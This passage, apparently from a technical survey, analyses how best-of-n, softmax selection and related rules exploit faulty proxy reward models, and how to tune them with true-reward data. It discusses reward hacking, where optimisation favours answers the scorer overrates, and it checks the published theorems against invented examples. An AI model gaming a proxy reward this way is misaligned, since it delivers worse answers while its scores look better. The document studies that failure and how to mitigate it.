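The proof uses the exact output distribution. An answer's density ratio is largest when the answer has the maximum score and all its rivals score 0, and the fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio in that case. The fraction never exceeds n, as with BoN, but it also never exceeds exp(R_max/T), a limit BoN lacks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a fixed sample budget limits BoN's KL divergence, but the limit disappears if n can grow. With softmax selection at a fixed T, the KL divergence stays below R_max/T however many samples the system draws.

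The second result is an upper bound on how much the true reward can improve on the base model. The bound is the sum of two terms, one that grows with the KL limit above and one that grows with the error of the proxy. Aminian and colleagues read this as a trade-off. Lowering T raises both the first term, which they want to be large, and the second, which they want to be small, so some intermediate T should be best. This conclusion is plausible, but the bound doesn't prove it, because a higher upper bound doesn't mean that the actual improvement is larger or smaller. The first term alone makes the bound uninformative when the fraction inside the logarithm is above e², about 7.4, because it then allows an improvement larger than R_max. With very many samples, this happens at every T below R_max/2.

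Their regret bound is more useful. It compares the rule with an ideal policy that always returns an answer of the highest true reward:

regret ≤ √ε_T · (√C(r̂) + √C(r*)) + R_max·√(2·log(1 + (C(r̂) − 1)/n)) + T·log C(r*).

C(r̂) is one over the probability that the base model gives a top-scoring answer under the proxy reward, and C(r*) is the same for the true reward. Both measure coverage and are large when the base model rarely gives such answers. The error measure ε_T is T·log E[exp((r* − r̂)²/T)], where the expectation is over base-model answers. It approaches the mean squared error as T grows and the largest squared error as T approaches 0.

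The first of the three terms comes from the scorer's mistakes and shrinks as T rises. The middle term comes from using finitely many samples and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last term comes from not always choosing the best answer and shrinks as T falls. For a fixed T, more samples therefore never weaken the guarantee, so a user can set n as large as the budget allows and adjust only T. Huang and colleagues' bound for BoN, in contrast, gets worse as n grows.

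The guarantee is numerically very weak, though. In the invented prompt, C(r̂) is 100 because overrated answers make up 1% of the base model's output. At T = 0.15, ε_T is 0.33, so the first term is at least 5.7, although no reward in the example exceeds 1. For long texts, C(r*) is enormous whenever only a few specific texts count as the best.

The proof gives a sharper bound if two of its steps are omitted. One replaces the ordinary mean squared error with the larger ε_T, and the other replaces the coverage of the tilt at temperature T with the coverage of the very top answers. Neither step is needed for a comparison with the tilt of the true reward at the same T. Without them, the bound for the invented prompt at T = 0.15 and very large n is about 0.35, while the actual regret is 0.08. The tilt's coverage number, 1 + CV², is only 3.6 at this temperature, but it climbs towards 100 as T falls.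 A low temperature does harm by concentrating the output on a small set of answers, where a scorer with a small average error may be badly wrong.

Aminian and colleagues also give a condition under which softmax selection has a better regret bound than BoN. Their argument requires a quantity to vanish as T approaches 0, but in the invented prompt it approaches log 100, about 4.6. Even a correct condition would only compare upper bounds, and the rule with the lower bound need not have lower regret. Huang and colleagues also prove that KL penalties cannot reach the best possible regret, which is another reason for caution.

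### Softness and reward hacking

Khalaf and colleagues describe softmax selection as a way of hedging against scores that overstate an answer's quality. The invented prompt allows a direct test. Its overrated 1% of answers have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the scorer is right about the rest. As n grows, softmax selection approaches the tilt, which gives these values:

| T | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
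|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At every temperature, the true reward under softmax selection levels off as n grows, while under BoN it falls towards zero. At T = 0.15, which is close to optimal, softmax selection with 256 samples has an expected true reward of 0.67, compared with 0.07 for BoN. This is a large benefit for anyone who must use many samples and can choose T well.

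But reward hacking can already be present in the limit. At T = 0.05 and n = 10, softmax selection resembles BoN and has a true reward of about 0.7. As n grows, the true reward falls to 0.36 while the proxy reward rises to 0.94. Softness eventually stops the decline, but the true reward can be far below its peak by then. This may be why Hsu and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall under softmax selection.

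The limit on the density ratio also gives less protection than it appears to. At T = 0.15 it is exp(1/0.15), or 786, which is higher than BoN's limit at n = 256. Suppose one answer in ten thousand mistakenly gets the maximum score and all others score 0. At this temperature and with very many samples, the rule would return an overrated answer 7% of the time. It does much better in the invented prompt, because most ordinary answers also have fairly high scores, which leaves the overrated ones a smaller share of the probability.

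Even at its best temperature, softmax selection gives a lower true reward than BoN with a tuned n, which reaches 0.74 at n = 10. The two rules return overrated answers about equally often (11% of the time for softmax selection and 10% for BoN), but the ordinary answers they return have an average quality of 0.75 under softmax selection and 0.82 under BoN. An overrated answer scores 0.1 more than the best ordinary one. At T = 0.15, softmax selection gives the overrated answer twice the weight, so it needs a fairly high temperature to keep overrated answers rare, which makes it less selective among the good ones. BoN with ten samples favours an overrated answer over the best ordinary one by only about 5%, because they are just one rank apart.

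Tuning both n and T is in principle never worse than tuning n alone, because setting T close to 0 recovers BoN. However, Khalaf and colleagues note that two parameters are harder to set than one.

### Scores with heavy tails

The previous comparison depends on how much the scorer overrates its mistakes. Suppose that the overrated answers keep their 1% share and their true reward of 0 but get a different proxy reward. With very large n and the best temperature for each case, softmax selection gives:

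| Proxy reward of overrated answers | Best T | True reward, softmax selection | True reward, BoN at its best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

BoN is unaffected because the ranking hasn't changed. Softmax selection needs a T so high that it barely distinguishes between ordinary answers. If the overrated answer's score rose further, the best result from softmax selection would approach the base model's 0.45.

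*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) makes a related objection to KL penalties in general. If scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score enormously while staying very close to the base model. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

Suppose that a base-model answer scores above t with probability 1/t², so that it scores above a million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that returns an answer above a million 0.1% of the time, and an ordinary base-model answer otherwise, raises the expected score by about 2,000, since answers above that threshold average two million. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because 99.9% of the answers are unchanged. With a higher threshold and a smaller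 fraction of such answers, the gain can be larger and the KL divergence smaller, so no KL penalty coefficient is large enough to prevent a policy from exploiting the errors.

This doesn't work when the tails fall exponentially. If the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), the KL divergence grows in proportion to the gain in score, so a large enough penalty on the divergence outweighs the gain.

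With heavy tails, Z is infinite at every temperature, so the tilt that softmax selection should converge to doesn't exist. In a sample of n scores with these tails, the gap between the two highest typically grows like √n. Once this gap is much larger than T, the top candidate has nearly all the probability and the rule behaves like BoN.

Aminian and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming bounded rewards. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so they consider it trivial that some answer attains the maximum score. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues extend their guarantee for the expected reward to unbounded scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but at a slower rate, of order 1/√n.

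When scores are bounded, the tilt exists and its KL divergence is at most R_max/T. How much this limits the divergence depends on the size of R_max relative to T. For example, if a scorer's ordinary answers differ by one point but its worst error is a hundred points, the limit at T = 1 is 100 nats.

A more practical remedy is to replace each score with its rank among the base model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the tails of the score distribution. In the invented prompt, softmax selection on ranks reaches a true reward of about 0.73 at its best temperature, however extreme the overrated score is. This nearly matches BoN, but it discards the information about gaps between scores that made the tilt more efficient in the three-answer example.

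### Tests on language models and robots

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues ran no tests on language models. Aminian and colleagues ran a small test with OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and prompts from AttaQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. The two scorers were ARMO-RM, which they treated as close to the true reward, and Beaver, a weaker 7-billion-parameter reward model. To approximate the true reward, they had GPT-4o rate how harmless each returned answer was.

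With the weak scorer, BoN's harmlessness rating fell at large n, and softmax selection reduced the fall. The results are plotted without numerical values, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The judge's instructions define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but ask for an answer of "1, 2, or 3", which may have added noise to the ratings. The judge didn't rate helpfulness, so a refusal could presumably earn the top score.

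The clearest numerical comparison comes from simulated robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator by making the robot arm respond too weakly to commands, making it respond too strongly, or adding noise to the predicted positions of objects. They measured the share of 600 episodes in which the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule.

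| Error in the simulator | BoN | Softmax selection at the best temperature tried |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without any selection, the robot succeeded in 43.8% of episodes. The gains of about four points in the first two rows are encouraging but uncertain. The standard error of each difference is nearly three points if we treat the episodes as independent, and the gains are for the best of four temperatures tested on the same tasks. Softmax selection with a faulty simulator also appears to have beaten BoN with an error-free one, which reached only 49.8%. This suggests that chance played some part. No temperature was best under all three errors, and Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation.

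They also divided the scores by their typical spread among candidates before applying the softmax, because the effect of a given T depends on the scale of the scores. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) uses an extended softmax rule to make simulated robots explore, and rescales the scores by their average at every step for the same reason.

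## Tuning the strength of selection with a little true-reward data (June 2025)

In the robot tests, the best temperature changed with the type of simulator error, and in the invented prompt a badly chosen T or n loses most of the benefit of selection. Khalaf and colleagues propose measuring the right strength of selection instead of guessing it. Their method sets n or T once, before the system goes into use, from a set of answers whose true reward is known or can be replaced by a trusted judge's scores.

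### The hacking threshold

θ is the parameter that sets how hard a rule selects, such as n or 1/T, and f(θ) is the expected true reward of the answer the rule returns. Khalaf and colleagues consider rules for which a larger θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Reward hacking occurs if some value θ† has f(θ) < f(θ†) for every θ > θ†, so any stronger selection gives a lower expected true reward even though the expected proxy reward keeps rising. They call the largest such θ† the hacking threshold.

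Taken literally, "largest" should be "smallest". If f rises to a peak and then falls steadily, every point from the peak onward has only lower values beyond it, so there is no largest such point. The smallest is the peak, which is what the method searches for.

### When the true reward has to fall

Khalaf and colleagues work with an answer's rank u instead of its proxy score. They represent the true reward as a curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers at rank u, and a selection rule as a density p_θ(u) over ranks. For BoN, this density is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

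Their theorem concludes that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It has three conditions:

- For any θ₁ < θ₂ and u₁ < u₂, p_θ₁(u₁)·p_θ₂(u₂) > p_θ₁(u₂)·p_θ₂(u₁). Raising θ therefore always shifts the odds towards higher ranks.
- The derivative ψ(u, θ) = ∂ log p_θ(u)/∂θ exists, is continuous in u and strictly increases with u. Statisticians call ψ the score function, which has nothing to do with the scores of a reward model.
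- The true reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

BoN meets the first two conditions, since its ψ is 1/n + log u. A corollary adds the condition that Q is smooth near both ends, and the slopes of Q there then predict the shape of f. If Q slopes up at the lowest ranks and down at the highest, the true reward rises and then falls, which is reward hacking. If the slopes are reversed, it falls and then rises, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. If neither slope is negative, the true reward improves steadily, and if neither is positive, it declines steadily.

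The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its rank is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.985 and 0.995, and 0 otherwise. This meets all the theorem's conditions, but the expected true reward under BoN rises from 0.21 at n = 1 to 0.22 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 8, rises to 0.39 near n = 109 and then falls again. The proof relies on a classical result that requires the product Q·ψ to stay fixed as θ changes. For BoN, the product changes with n because ψ changes sign at u = exp(−1/n).

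The corollary also fails on the invented prompt. The prompt's Q rises in a straight line to 0.9 at u = 0.99, then drops to 0 and stays there because the top 1% of answers are all worthless. The slope at the top is therefore zero, so the corollary predicts steady improvement.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the BoNBoN paper.) They start from the change in true reward that one more sample brings:

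f(n+1) − f(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1−u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ is the chance that all n earlier answers rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one ranks above it. The new sample therefore changes the true reward by the difference in Q between the old best rank and the new one. The paper uses this to show that f has no more turning points than Q. If Q turns only finitely often, f moves in the direction of Q's last change for large n, so the true reward must eventually fall if that change is downward. On the invented prompt, Q turns once, at the drop, so f has a single peak.

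Gui, Shao and colleagues work out which scoring errors make Q fall at the top when the proxy is a bounded true reward plus independent error. As in Gao and colleagues' case, normally distributed errors never make the true reward fall as n grows. With errors whose tails are exactly exponential, the true reward levels off above the base model's average. With heavier tails, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the true reward returns to the base model's average. Some finite n is then best if any n beats the base model. Normal errors can also do harm when they are larger for bad answers, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad answers, and the true reward can fall below the base model's average.

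They checked this in simulations with n up to 512. The true reward clearly fell in all 24 cases where the errors followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which gives lighter tails, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although according to their theory it must fall at some larger n. A true reward that rises throughout a test therefore doesn't show that larger n is safe.

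### Solving for the threshold

At a smooth peak the derivative of f is zero. Since f(θ) = ∫ Q(u)·p_θ(u) du, and the derivative of p_θ is ψ·p_θ,

f′(θ) = E_θ[Q(u)·ψ(u, θ)] = Cov_θ(Q(u), ψ(u, θ)).

The second step works because p_θ always integrates to one, so ψ has mean zero. The hacking threshold is therefore a point where the true reward and ψ are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns. For BoN, the constant 1/n drops out and the condition is Cov(Q(u), log u) = 0. Higher-ranked returned answers tend to have higher true reward below the threshold and lower true reward above it.

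For softmax selection on ranks, the derivative with respect to 1/T is also a covariance, between Q(u) and u. It must be computed within each batch of n candidates, weighted by their selection probabilities, and then averaged over batches. The derivation is in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a simpler condition, a single covariance over all returned answers, which is exact only in the limit of large n.

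On the invented prompt, f(n) = 0.99ⁿ × 0.9n/(n+1), and it is easiest to differentiate the logarithm:

log 0.99 + 1/n − 1/(n+1) = 0, so n(n+1) = −1/log 0.99 ≈ 99.5.

This gives n ≈ 9.5. The whole numbers on either side, 9 and 10, give exactly the same true reward, 0.74.

If a small share q of answers is overrated in this way, the same calculation puts the threshold near 1/√q. With one overrated answer in ten thousand, BoN should stop at about 100 samples, long before it is likely to draw one. By then an extra sample improves the best ordinary answer so little that even a tiny risk of drawing an overrated one outweighs the gain. True reward is also fairly flat around its peak. On the invented prompt it is at least 0.70 for any n from 5 to 20, so a rough estimate of the threshold is good enough as long as it is not far too high.

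### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues use to find the threshold from data. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers from the base model, each with a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Sort them by proxy reward and replace each score with its rank between 0 and 1.
3. Pick a selection rule and write down its p_θ and ψ.
4. For a trial value of θ, multiply each answer's true reward by ψ and p_θ at its rank, add up the products and multiply by the spacing between ranks. The result estimates f′(θ).
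5. Adjust θ by a standard root-finding method until the estimate is zero. For BoN, round to the nearest whole number.

Softmax selection has no simple formula for p_θ, so the algorithm simulates many batches of n ranks.

HedgeTune needs no access to the language model beyond its answers. The true rewards can come from a gold reward, even one that costs too much to run on every request. In their conference slides, Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time step that needs a small set of pairs of proxy and true rewards. They give no minimum size for this set, and their paper's experiments used 12,600 to 60,000 answers per prompt.

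The invented prompt gives a rough idea of how many labels are needed. Among 100 labelled answers, there is a 37% chance that none is overrated, in which case the true reward appears to rise forever and there is no threshold to find. Among 1,000, typically 7 to 13 are overrated, and the estimated threshold falls between about 8 and 11. Rarer errors need more labels but matter less at moderate n. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that an error confined to the top share δ of ranks can change the true reward at n by at most nδ times the reward's range. With 64 samples, an error in the top 0.01% of answers changes it by at most about 0.6% of that range.

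The search for a zero derivative can land on a trough, where the true reward is lowest, because the derivative is zero there too. Khalaf and colleagues found troughs in some of their experiments. It is safer to estimate f at every n from the same labelled answers and choose the n with the highest estimate. If n answers are drawn at random from a pool of K, the answer with the j-th lowest score in the pool is the best of them with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of f(n) is the average of the true rewards weighted by these probabilities.

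### Best-of-Poisson

BoN's strength can be adjusted only in whole samples, and going from one sample to two already adds 0.19 nats of KL divergence. Softmax selection can be adjusted smoothly, but it has two parameters to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has a single continuous parameter, μ. It draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 answers, and returns the highest-scoring one.

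The density follows in two lines. The returned rank is at most x if the guaranteed answer ranks at most x, which has probability x, and all the others do too. For a Poisson number of others, the second probability is exp(−μ(1−x)). The product is x·exp(μ(x−1)), and its derivative is the density

(μx + 1)·exp(μ(x−1)).

The density ratio is highest at the top rank, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of answers generated. BoN with that many samples has the same maximum.

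The density is also very close to the exponential tilt of the rank. Khalaf and colleagues found that, at equal expected rank, best-of-Poisson never needs more than 0.007 nats of extra KL divergence. The true gap seems to be smaller. At μ = 3, best-of-Poisson has an expected rank of 0.772 and a divergence of 0.4946 nats, against 0.4939 for the tilt. BoN was already close, with a gap of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.005 at n = 10, so the main benefit of best-of-Poisson is smooth control over the strength of selection. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that it can imitate models trained with different KL penalties without training any of them. But the result only concerns the tilt of the rank. Like BoN, best-of-Poisson ignores the sizes of the score differences, even when they matter, as in the three-answer example.

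Drawing a random number of answers is also slightly less efficient. With ten answers on average, the expected rank of the chosen answer is 0.901, compared with 0.909 for BoN with exactly ten. On the invented prompt, the three rules do almost equally well once their strength is properly tuned. The best true reward is 0.733 for best-of-Poisson (at μ ≈ 9.4), 0.732 for softmax selection on ranks with very many samples, and 0.740 for BoN.

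### Tests of tuned selection

Khalaf and colleagues began with a toy problem in which the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1−u), scaled to a maximum of 1. Their formula for BoN gives an expected true reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 13, and 0.32 at n = 80. HedgeTune found the correct thresholds for BoN and best-of-Poisson. For softmax selection, they report that the simple estimators were numerically unstable and that their theorem gives no guarantee.

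They then generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and used a trained reward model's scores as the true reward. To make a faulty proxy, they reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of answers. They measured quality as the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. Under both BoN and best-of-Poisson, this chance rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. With only the top 5% reversed, softmax selection at its best temperature did about 10% better than BoN from roughly n = 50 onwards, though BoN could have used a smaller n.

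The most realistic test used AlpacaFarm's prompts, with its human-preference reward model as the gold reward. The proxies were 44-million-parameter Pythia models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. In those cases, tuned softmax selection matched the best true reward of BoN and best-of-Poisson, and its true reward then stayed nearly flat as n grew. Some proxies were misleading from the start, so the best setting was to return a base-model answer. The results are plotted without numerical values. The tuned results may be somewhat optimistic, because no separate prompts for choosing the parameters are described.

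The conference version added tests on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning reduced reward hacking there too, even with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

Gui, Shao and colleagues ran a stricter check by choosing the cap on n with one half of the data and measuring its benefit on the other. They used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 task-scorer pairs. The procedure lowers n below 32 only if the top eighth of answers by score has a below-average true reward on the first half.

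| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | Cap on n | Softmax selection on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairings | 0.0085 | 0.0068 |
| The 6 pairings with a bad top eighth | 0.0924 | 0.0916 |

The cap helps a lot in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest. All six bad pairings involved writing code. The two methods did equally well within the error, which is consistent with the invented prompt. A simple measure of how well the scorer ranks answers predicted the bad pairings nearly as well as the check on the top eighth, so a user may not need a special diagnostic.

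*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the idea to several parameters. It combines the base model, at an adjustable temperature, with several reward models, and tunes the weight of each on a small set of trusted labels. The reported results keep improving with more samples and beat BoN, but some of this may come from the combined models scoring better.

### One threshold for many scorers and prompts

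A threshold needs new calibration whenever the scorer, its input or the kind of task changes. Among the code-writing pairings, accuracy with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and was 0.059 lower by n = 32. With three other reward models, including one of 340 billion parameters, any selection made the answers worse. Changing the scorer's input can also move the threshold. In another experiment by Gui, Shao and colleagues, a reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 64 and hardly fell afterwards when the model was given both question and answer, but peaked at n = 4 and was 0.06 lower by n = 256 when it was given only the answers.

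Prompts also differ, so a threshold set on the average can suit none of them. Suppose the scorer overrates 10% of answers on half the prompts and is perfect on the other half, with ordinary answers again worth between 0 and 0.9. The average true reward peaks at n = 5, at about 0.60. But the first group does best at n = 3 and the second keeps improving as n grows, so using n = 3 for the first and n = 64 for the second would raise the average to 0.69.

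The average also lacks the simple shape that the theorem guarantees. It falls from its peak to 0.443 near n = 55 and then rises to 0.45, although neither group's curve changes direction more than once. Gui, Shao and colleagues recommend using separate curves for groups of prompts in such cases, which multiplies the number of labels needed.

New prompts have no labels, so a method that adjusts to each prompt must work without them. The adaptive rule of Hsu and colleagues needs only the candidates' scores, and in their tests it largely avoided the fall in true reward. They acknowledge that its estimate can be wrong when the scores have several separate peaks. Faulty scorers may produce this pattern by scoring a cluster of overrated answers above the ordinary ones.

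Gui, Shao and colleagues tried a related signal, the spread of the top scores, as a predictor of where a cap on n would help. On their scale, random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The spread got 0.355, while the check that uses true-reward labels got 0.983. They could not test the adaptive rule itself because their data lacked the information needed to put the scores on the rule's 0-to-1 scale.

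## Judging by win rate, and sampling from the top fraction (March 2026)

A cap on n tuned with true-reward labels can be wrong for a different scorer or prompt, so a rule that stays reliable at any n would still be useful. It was also unclear whether BoN with a good n needed replacing. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that BoN cannot always reach the best possible regret, but in their tests BoN with a tuned n did about as well as the chi-squared method. Block, a co-author of that paper, and Sriraman then studied this mismatch between theory and experiment.

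Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate against the base model, instead of the expected true reward used in the earlier analysis. They measure the scorer's error by the share of comparisons it gets wrong, instead of its mean squared error. Under these measures, they prove that no selection rule can improve on well-tuned BoN by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. BoN still gets worse when n is too large, so they also propose replacing it with a rule that returns a random answer from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates.

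### Counting wrong comparisons

Their objection to squared error is that it depends on the scale of the scores, while BoN uses only their order. The new measure is the pairwise error, ε_pw. Let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if reward r puts answer y above y′, 1/2 if they tie, and 0 if y is lower. Then

ε_pw = E[ |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)| ],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the base model. If there are no ties, this is the chance that the proxy reward picks the wrong winner. In the invented prompt, where 1% of answers are overrated, the scorer is wrong exactly when one answer of the pair is overrated and the other is not. This gives ε_pw = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

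Either error measure can be small while the other is large. If r̂ is a hundred times r*, the pairwise error is zero and the squared error is huge. For the opposite case, Sriraman and Block take a base model that gives an excellent answer with probability p and otherwise gives answers nearly equal to each other in quality. The scorer adds a tiny random error, up or down, to each true reward. Its squared error can be arbitrarily small, but it still misorders many of the near-identical answers, and ε_pw is at least (1−p)²/4. With p = 0.1, the scorer gets at least a fifth of all comparisons wrong, though few of those mistakes matter because the answers are almost equally good.

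### What a small pairwise error leaves open

A small ε_pw does not guarantee a good expected reward. Suppose the best 1% of base-model answers have a true reward of 1 and the rest have distinct rewards close to 0. The scorer ranks everything correctly, except that it swaps the best 1% with the next 1%. It misranks a pair only when the pair contains one answer from each group, so ε_pw is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

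Sampling from the scorer's top 1% then gives almost no reward, while sampling from the truly best 1% gives a reward of 1. Their win rates against the base model are still close, at 0.985 and 0.995, because the swapped answers beat nearly everything else the base model writes, though only by negligible margins.

Sriraman and Block prove a more extreme version in which true rewards have no upper limit. Their scorer gives the same top score to a group of answers. A small part of the group is worthless, and the selection rule favours that part most. Shrinking the worthless part makes ε_pw arbitrarily small, and raising the value of the rest makes the loss arbitrarily large.

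They accept this limitation because they doubt numerical true rewards. Those doubts are reasonable for matters of taste, but less so when some bad answers are much worse than others. A dull answer and a dangerous one may both lose nearly every comparison, so the win rate hardly distinguishes them.

### The E_M divergence

A bound on regret also needs a measure of how hard it is to match the comparison policy, π*, using answers drawn from the base model. Sriraman and Block use the E_M divergence:

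E_M(π*‖π_ref) = Σ_y max(π*(y) − M·π_ref(y), 0).

The divergence E_M is the part of π*'s probability that lies above a ceiling of M times the base model's probability. It is zero if the density ratio of π* never exceeds M. A policy that samples only from the base model's best 1% of answers has a density ratio of 100 on them. Its E_100 is therefore 0, but its E_10 is 0.9, because a ceiling of 10 allows at most a tenth of the probability to fall on those answers.

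E_M is also the total variation distance from π* to the nearest policy whose density ratios are all at most M. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. Lowering every density ratio above M to M, then spreading the freed probability over answers whose ratios are still below M, gives this nearest policy.

The 2025 paper used the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the base model. E_M is at most about χ²/M, so a small chi-squared divergence implies a small E_M, but a small E_M does not imply a small chi-squared divergence. Suppose π* behaves like the base model except that, once in a thousand times, it gives an answer that has probability one in a billion under the base model. Its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, while its E_M is at most 0.001 for every M above 1. E_M seems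 the more sensible measure, because a policy that is hard to imitate only once in a thousand times should not count as hard to imitate.

### The bound for best-of-n

For any M, the win-rate regret of BoN against π* is at most

E_M(π*‖π_ref) + (M + n)·ε_pw + exp(−n/M).

With M = n/log(1/ε_pw), the last term shrinks to ε_pw, which leaves a term of order n·ε_pw and the E_M divergence at an M a little below n. The first grows with n, because a harder search finds more of the answers that the scorer misjudges. The second falls, because more samples make it easier to match π*. (The published theorem multiplies n·ε_pw by a further log(1/ε_pw), which the proof does not need.)

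The proof relies on one fact about capped policies. If a policy returns no answer more than M times as often as the base model does, it meets the scorer's wrong comparisons at most M times as often. Its win rates under the proxy reward and the true reward therefore differ by at most M·ε_pw. The argument then has three parts:

1. Replace π* by the nearest policy with a density ratio of at most M, and judge it by the proxy reward instead of the true one. The replacement costs at most E_M and the change of judge at most M·ε_pw.
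2. Compare this capped policy with BoN, both judged by the proxy. Rejection sampling could imitate the capped policy by accepting each of the n draws with a probability proportional to its density ratio. It accepts one draw in M on average, so the chance that it accepts none is at most exp(−n/M). Whichever draw it accepts, BoN returns one from the same batch that scores at least as high.
3. Judge BoN by the true reward again. Its density ratio is at most n, so this costs at most n·ε_pw.

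The bound is loose when the numbers are realistic. In the invented prompt, a π* that samples from the truly best tenth of answers has a win rate of 0.95. The bound on BoN's regret is then never below about 0.7, but a single random answer has a regret of only 0.45, and BoN's actual regret at n = 10 is 0.13. A scorer that picks the wrong winner in a quarter of all pairs has ε_pw = 0.25, and the term n·ε_pw alone reaches 1 at n = 4. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret changes with n and the scorer's error, but not for predicting any particular system's performance.

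### Why no rule can do much better

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound. For any selection rule and any ε below 1/2, there is a case with ε_pw ≤ ε in which the rule's regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε + E_M(π*‖π_ref) over all M. The upper bound for tuned BoN is of the same order apart from the logarithm. Sriraman and Block assume that the base model spreads its probability so thinly that no single answer has a noticeable share, which is a fair description of long texts.

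In the difficult case, the scorer gives every answer the same score, so its scores carry no information. At least half of the base model's output consists of answers that the rule returns at most twice as often as the base model does, since otherwise the rule's probabilities would sum to more than one. An adversary picks a small set of these answers, with a total base-model probability of ε, and makes them the only good ones. The scorer misjudges a pair only when one answer is good and the other is bad, and then only by half a point, so ε_pw stays below ε.

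With ε = 0.01, the rule returns a good answer at most 2% of the time. A comparison policy that returns good answers 20 times as often as the base model does so 20% of the time. The regret is half the difference, 0.09. The smallest value of M·ε + E_M is 0.20, which agrees with the regret to within a small constant.

This is a worst-case result. With a scorer that has no information, neither BoN nor any other rule does better than a single random answer. The lower bound shows that no rule has a much better guarantee than tuned BoN across all cases with the same ε_pw and E_M, but another rule can do much better in a particular case.

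A second lower bound is on the number of samples. Suppose the scorer is perfect, one answer in M is good, and π* returns only good answers. If none of the n draws is good, the regret is 1/2 whatever the rule returns, so the average regret is at least (1 − 1/M)ⁿ/2. With M = 100, a regret of 0.05 requires at least 229 draws. BoN needs about this many, so Sriraman and Block call it optimal in computation as well as in its use of the scorer.

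All of this assumes a well-chosen n, which a user still needs true-reward data to find.

### Sampling from the top 1/M

To separate caution from the number of samples, Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − R_max·E_M(π‖π_ref),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The answer turns out to be a familiar-looking rule, and two steps are enough to find it.

First, the best policy never needs to exceed the ceiling, which is M times the base model's probability of returning each answer. If a policy exceeds it, moving the excess probability to answers below the ceiling lowers the expected proxy reward by at most R_max per unit moved and lowers the penalty by exactly R_max per unit, so the objective does not get worse. The same holds for a penalty stronger than R_max, but a weaker one can make exceeding the ceiling worthwhile and complicate the solution.

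To maximise the expected proxy reward when no density ratio may exceed M, we give the highest-scoring answer M times its base-model probability, then do the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. This happens when the chosen answers make up 1/M of the base model's output. The optimal policy therefore samples from the base model's top 1/M of answers by proxy reward, in proportion to their base-model probabilities. Although the objective uses the numerical scores, the solution depends only on their order, so an extremely high score has no more influence than one just inside the top fraction.

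In practice the system draws n answers, sorts them by proxy reward, breaks ties at random, and returns a uniformly random one of the top k, where k is n/M rounded up. It returns any given answer at most n/k times as often as the base model would, and n/k is at most M. When n is no larger than M, k is 1 and the rule is plain BoN. Unlike the chi-squared method, it has no threshold to estimate and no rejection step.

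The regret bound, leaving out small constants, is

E_M(π*‖π_ref) + M·ε_pw + 1/n.

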